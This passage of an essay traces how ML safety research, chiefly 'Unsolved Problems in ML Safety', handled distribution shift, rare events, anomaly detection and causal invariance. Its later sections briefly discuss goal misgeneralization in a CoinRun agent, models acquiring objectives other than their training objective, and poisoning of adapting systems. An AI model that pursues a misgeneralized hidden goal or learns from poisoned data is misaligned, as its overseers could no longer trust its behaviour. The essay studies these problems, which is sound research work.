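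The assumption is weakest where data are scarce or come from few sources. If sicker patients always go to the hospital with the sharper scanner, more scans from that hospital will only strengthen the association between sharper images and sicker patients, and causal methods don't supply the missing variation either.

Large language models have not removed the problem of distribution shift. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers that use such models to recognize malicious prompts, each on a dataset left out of its training. With Llama-3.1-8B, the loss from leaving a dataset out was 8.4 percentage points. Seven standard remedies, most of them from domain generalization, changed accuracy on the unseen datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst remedy removed the internal features that identify a prompt's source dataset. Those features overlapped with the ones that identify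 malicious prompts, so removing them discarded some of the information the classifier needed.

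## Unsolved Problems in ML Safety, 2021

By 2021 the researchers who had built the detectors, ImageNet-C and AugMix had working methods, but no single document explained how they fitted together. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) turned this work into a research programme. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written *Concrete Problems*, and the new paper revises that list five years later. The new agenda covers robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (noticing them), alignment (giving systems the right objectives) and systemic safety (protecting the software and institutions around them).

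The paper covers distribution shift under robustness, as the danger of rare and extreme events, and under monitoring, as anomaly detection, another name for OOD detection. It has no separate section on distribution shift.

Unsolved Problems in ML Safety leaves out causal invariance. None of the 210 works cited in its June 2022 revision proposes a method for finding relations that hold across environments, and the agenda doesn't discuss spurious correlations. It recommends WILDS as a robustness benchmark but doesn't mention the WILDS paper's results for invariant risk minimization (IRM). It does call for detectors that help explain how an anomaly arose, which is a causal question, but about a single event.

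Hendrycks and colleagues call their list non-exhaustive and don't explain why it leaves out invariance. They probably knew about the idea, since two of them, Schulman and Steinhardt, had co-authored "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), which discusses causal identification.

### Rare events and unknown unknowns

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" takes the term "Black Swan" from the writer Nassim Taleb, who uses it for a rare event that has an extreme effect and that almost nobody expected. One of the paper's examples is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs overreacted to odd market movements and then to one another, erasing a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "known unknowns", hazards that people have identified but only partly understand, from "unknown unknowns", which nobody has identified. They note that the same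 event can be both, like the stock market crash of 1987, which a few people foresaw and which surprised everyone else.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" uses the stop sign as an everyday example. A sign may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on a panel of lights. Sometimes a driver should ignore one, such as a sign printed on a shirt, painted on the side of a bus or held upside down by a traffic officer. Each case is rare, but an error can kill someone.

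Some of these cases differ from the cow on the beach because the surroundings affect the correct answer. A driver must obey a stop sign at the roadside but not one printed on a T-shirt. Pasting cows onto random backgrounds would help a classifier, but doing the same with stop signs and labelling them all "stop" would teach a car to brake for T-shirts. A causally invariant model could still use the surroundings, because the rule for which signs drivers must obey is stable from city to city. But a network could learn that rule only from data that included enough misplaced signs.

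Hendrycks and colleagues warn that massive datasets have not solved the problem. Models trained on internet data and petabytes of driving data still fail in rare road situations, they write, citing a 2021 presentation by the carmaker Tesla. A simple model of a long tail shows why data might help so slowly. Suppose that unusual situations come in endlessly many kinds, and that the $k$-th most common kind makes up a share $0.61/k^2$ of them. After $n$ random training examples of unusual situations, the expected share of new ones that belong to a kind absent from training is roughly

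$$\frac{0.69}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With a million examples, about one unusual situation in 1,450 is of a new kind. With a hundred million, about one in 14,500 is, so a hundred times as much data reduces the share only tenfold. At that rate, a fleet of cars that met a million unusual situations a day would still meet about 70 of a new kind. The cars may handle some of these correctly, and real tails may be thinner or thicker than this one.

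The warning came in the same year as CLIP's strong results on natural shifts. The agenda cites CLIP, but as an example of hidden capabilities, because users discovered after its release that adding a phrase about a video game engine improved the images it helped generate. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that data and model size largely determine performance, and conclude that researchers should look for unusual data instead of just more data.

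The focus on rare events also answers Leike and colleagues' argument that safety research should give robustness lower priority because incentives already favour it. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that incentives encourage some robustness, but argue that these incentives do not extend to events outside anyone's experience. That left safety researchers a part of the problem that industry would probably neglect. Industry is less likely to neglect a broken correlation that lowers a hospital's diagnostic accuracy every day, because the hospital and its supplier have reason to correct it. This may help explain why spurious correlations received so little attention, although Hendrycks and colleagues do not make this argument.

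### What the agenda recommends

Hendrycks and colleagues first recommend benchmarks with extreme shifts that are difficult even for people. They prefer "wild" shifts, which cause large drops in accuracy, to "mild" ones. Some benchmarks could use simulated data that imitate the structure of real rare events, as developers of self-driving cars already do. Others could be interactive environments in which random shocks permanently change what happens next, or in which a system's outputs alter the conditions it later faces.

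For training, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" recommends unusual data sources and new forms of augmentation that produce images "not easy or possible to create naturally". It cites AugMix and PixMix, a later method that mixes photographs with fractals and other abstract pictures.

Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend adaptation, in which a model continues to change during use. One method they cite adjusts a network on unlabelled inputs to make its predictions more confident. This could help when fog has made familiar objects harder to recognize. It is riskier when a correlation has reversed, because a classifier that relies on the misleading cue may already be confident in its wrong answers, which the method would reinforce. The paper raises a different danger, that attackers could poison the data an adapting system learns from, and recommends research on defences.

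Under monitoring, Hendrycks and colleagues mainly recommend anomaly detection. They compare future AI operators with the operators of nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, who avoid most catastrophes partly by investigating small irregularities. AI operators would need detectors that catch most hazards without raising so many false alarms that people stop responding. The detectors should also help separate harmless anomalies from dangerous ones. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that, five years after the first baseline, detectors for large images still could not reliably recognize random noise as unfamiliar if they had not seen it before.

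### Known variation and unforeseen events

Invariance methods learn from differences between known environments, so they seem poorly suited to the agenda's focus on events unlike anything in those environments. Augmentation may have a similar limit, because it also depends on someone's idea of what may vary.

Liu and colleagues describe a family of methods, distributionally robust optimization, that states such assumptions openly. The developer chooses a set $Q$ of possible conditions and trains the model to minimize its error in the worst of them:

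$$\min_f \; \sup_{q \in Q} \; R_q(f)$$

Augmentation usually minimizes an average rather than a maximum, but it also prepares a model only for conditions that the chosen edits can imitate. For minimax REx, $Q$ contains weighted combinations of the training environments, extended somewhat beyond the observed range. In the theory of causal invariance, $Q$ contains every condition that can result from changing variables other than the target by any amount, as long as the target still responds to its causes in the same way.

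That last set includes many unforeseen events, even values far outside the training data, so a correct causal model offers some protection against Black Swans.

That model is hard to find because the training environments must already differ in the cue that later becomes misleading. An extreme event can also change how the target responds to its causes. In the Flash Crash, trading programs reacted to one another's sales, so a relation between orders and prices learned on calm days probably no longer held.

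Augmentation has a similar weakness, as the French storefronts showed. PixMix and the other unusual data sources rely on variety instead of predicting what a network will encounter. A network that has learned to handle many strange images, such as fractals, may also handle strange images it hasn't seen. AugMix's partial success on Mintun and colleagues' dissimilar corruptions offers some support for this.

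The focus on rare events is thus a weak reason to prefer augmentation to invariance, and a better reason to work on detection, which does not require predicting the events. Detectors can still miss new combinations of familiar things.

### How the authors chose problems

Hendrycks and colleagues rate each problem for importance, neglectedness and tractability. A problem gets the lowest tractability rating if conceptual obstacles make a large research effort unlikely to succeed, or if progress would need far more advanced systems. It gets the highest if there are obvious opportunities for quick progress. They give anomaly detection the highest tractability rating and robustness to Black Swans the middle one.

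The choice of audience mattered too. In a later series of posts, *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and a co-author explain that the agenda was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. In the posts, they focus on problems suited to experiments and try to avoid "capabilities externalities", which arise when safety research speeds up AI progress in general.

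In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a talk to other researchers, Hendrycks illustrates this concern with a team that trains on ten times more data, sees its detection score rise and announces an advance in safety. He doubts that the team has done much for safety, since the model has simply become better at most things. He wants researchers to report a measure of general capability alongside the safety measure, and to show that the safety score rose by more than the usual trend predicts. Effective robustness applies much the same test to accuracy under shift.

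Measurement was also a way to recruit researchers. *Devising ML Metrics*, published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks directs, argues that anyone who wants to influence machine learning must define its measures of progress. It describes benchmarks as crucial to "capturing the attention of researchers" and says good ones should, among other qualities, be easy to use, low in cost and connected to a real problem.

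None of these sources applies the criteria to causal invariance, so how it would have scored can only be inferred. The concern about capabilities should have counted in its favour, because the improvement it aims for is easy to distinguish from general progress. A classifier that ignores a misleading background does worse on familiar data but better after the correlation between background and label reverses.

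Invariance would probably have scored worse on tractability and measurement, given IRM's theoretical problems and its results on DomainBed and WILDS. IRM's clearest success was on Colored MNIST, which was easy to use and needed little compute but had little connection to a real problem.

The later posts still recommend work on anomaly detection despite poor results. They lower its tractability rating from three points to two and call detecting unusual images one of the hardest problems in image understanding. But unlike invariance in 2021, detection had an accepted score and dozens of possible test sets, so researchers could publish small improvements even while the problem remained far from solved.

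A simpler explanation is that the authors may have recommended what they knew well without ever comparing it with invariance. Hendrycks says in the talk that anomaly detection was the first safety area he worked in. He was also the lead author of four of the five works that the agenda cites as robustness benchmarks or augmentation methods, with WILDS the exception.

The posts also have no full entry on distribution shift. The only full entry in their robustness section is adversarial robustness, although the section's introduction still mentions unforeseen events and Tesla's difficulties. Hendrycks and his co-author do not explain the omission. One possible reason is that work on natural shifts is hard to separate from work on general capabilities, since Miller and colleagues had found that accuracy on natural shifts usually rises with ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training, by contrast,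 often lowers ordinary accuracy.

Funding records fit these preferences but are weak evidence of what caused them. Hendrycks held fellowships from the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy when he worked on the agenda. The Future of Life Institute had funded outlier exposure and ImageNet-C, and Open Philanthropy had funded *Accuracy on the Line*. Safety funders supported detection and robustness benchmarks, but the papers' acknowledgements don't show whether those funders received or rejected proposals on invariance.

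The largest sum came later, in a $20 million National Science Foundation call for safety proposals that Hendrycks announces in his talk. The call followed a year of negotiation and help from Open Philanthropy. It could have encouraged academics to adopt the agenda's problems, but it came too late to influence the choices made between 2016 and 2021.

### Competent errors and goal misgeneralization

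Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend studying "competent errors", in which an agent skilfully carries out the wrong routine. These failures are neither rare nor extreme. The paper's example is a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on objective robustness, which Langosco di Langosco, Koch and their co-authors later retitled *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

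*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* also warns that Black Swans could cause systems to misgeneralize and pursue incorrect goals. The CoinRun agent pursued the wrong goal after a much smaller change, when the coin was moved to a new place.

Rewards alone could not have taught the agent the right goal, because running to the wall earned as much as seeking the coin in every training level. Suppose the developer moves the coin in a share $q$ of the levels, and that an agent heading for the wall misses it there. If a coin is worth 1 point and neither kind of agent makes other mistakes, the average rewards are

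$$\text{seeks the coin: } 1, \qquad \text{seeks the wall: } 1 - q$$

Seeking the coin is now better for any $q$ above zero. The cow example needed a much larger share of new data, because shape was an imperfect guide to the animal. In CoinRun the coin always earns the reward, so in principle ordinary training does not favor running to the wall once some levels place the coin elsewhere. In practice, a tiny $q$ gives the agent little incentive to change. If the developer moved the coin in one level in a thousand, an agent that ran to the wall would lose only 0.001 points on average.

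An invariance method would also need levels in which the coin's position varied. Ordinary training on such levels may be sufficient, so the choice of training data matters more here than the choice of method. This supports the agenda's interest in varied environments, but moving the coin is an ordinary change, and someone still has to think of it.

The agenda's section on alignment describes a related danger, in which a system breaks its objective into smaller goals and starts to pursue them for their own sake. It cites a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on models that acquire objectives different from the one used to train them. *Pragmatic AI Safety* lists this problem only as a possible further area, and argues that research on regulating such goals must wait for more capable systems. That may be right for agents that delegate tasks to other agents, but it applies less well to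 the simpler error in CoinRun, which researchers had already produced in ordinary game-playing agents by 2021.

### Later safety research on distribution shift

Detection remains central to at least one recent agenda, Plaut's. That agenda relies more on asking for help, and less on new augmentation or benchmarks, than the 2021 agenda does.

Using benchmarks to lead research has also drawn criticism. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. They recommend applying established risk management principles, using probabilistic measures, and stating clearly what benchmarks can and cannot measure. Unknown unknowns are hard for any benchmark to cover, because its designers can only include events they have already identified.

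Unlike the 2021 agenda, Liu and colleagues classify shifts by their causes. They object that earlier writers linked distribution shift to safety only through informal analogies or a single goal, such as robustness. Their categories include spurious correlation, which the agenda left out, but their safety goals are mostly nearer-term concerns such as fairness and security.

They also describe methods that need no environment labels, one of the practical obstacles to using IRM. Just Train Twice trains a simple model in the ordinary way, gives extra weight to the examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model on the reweighted data. In the pooled cow photographs, the first model would follow the background and fail on the 15% where it is misleading. If each of those photographs counts $\lambda$ times, the second model follows shape when the two cues conflict as soon as

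$$0.15 \times 0.80 \times \lambda > 0.85 \times 0.20, \qquad \text{that is, when } \lambda > 1.42$$

The left side is the total weight of photographs in which only shape gives the correct label, and the right side is the weight of those in which only background does. A modest extra weight is therefore enough, and nobody has to record the country or name the misleading cue. But the method depends on the first model's mistakes. If every cow in the training data stood on grass and every camel on sand, a model that used only the background would make no mistakes, so there would be nothing to reweight.
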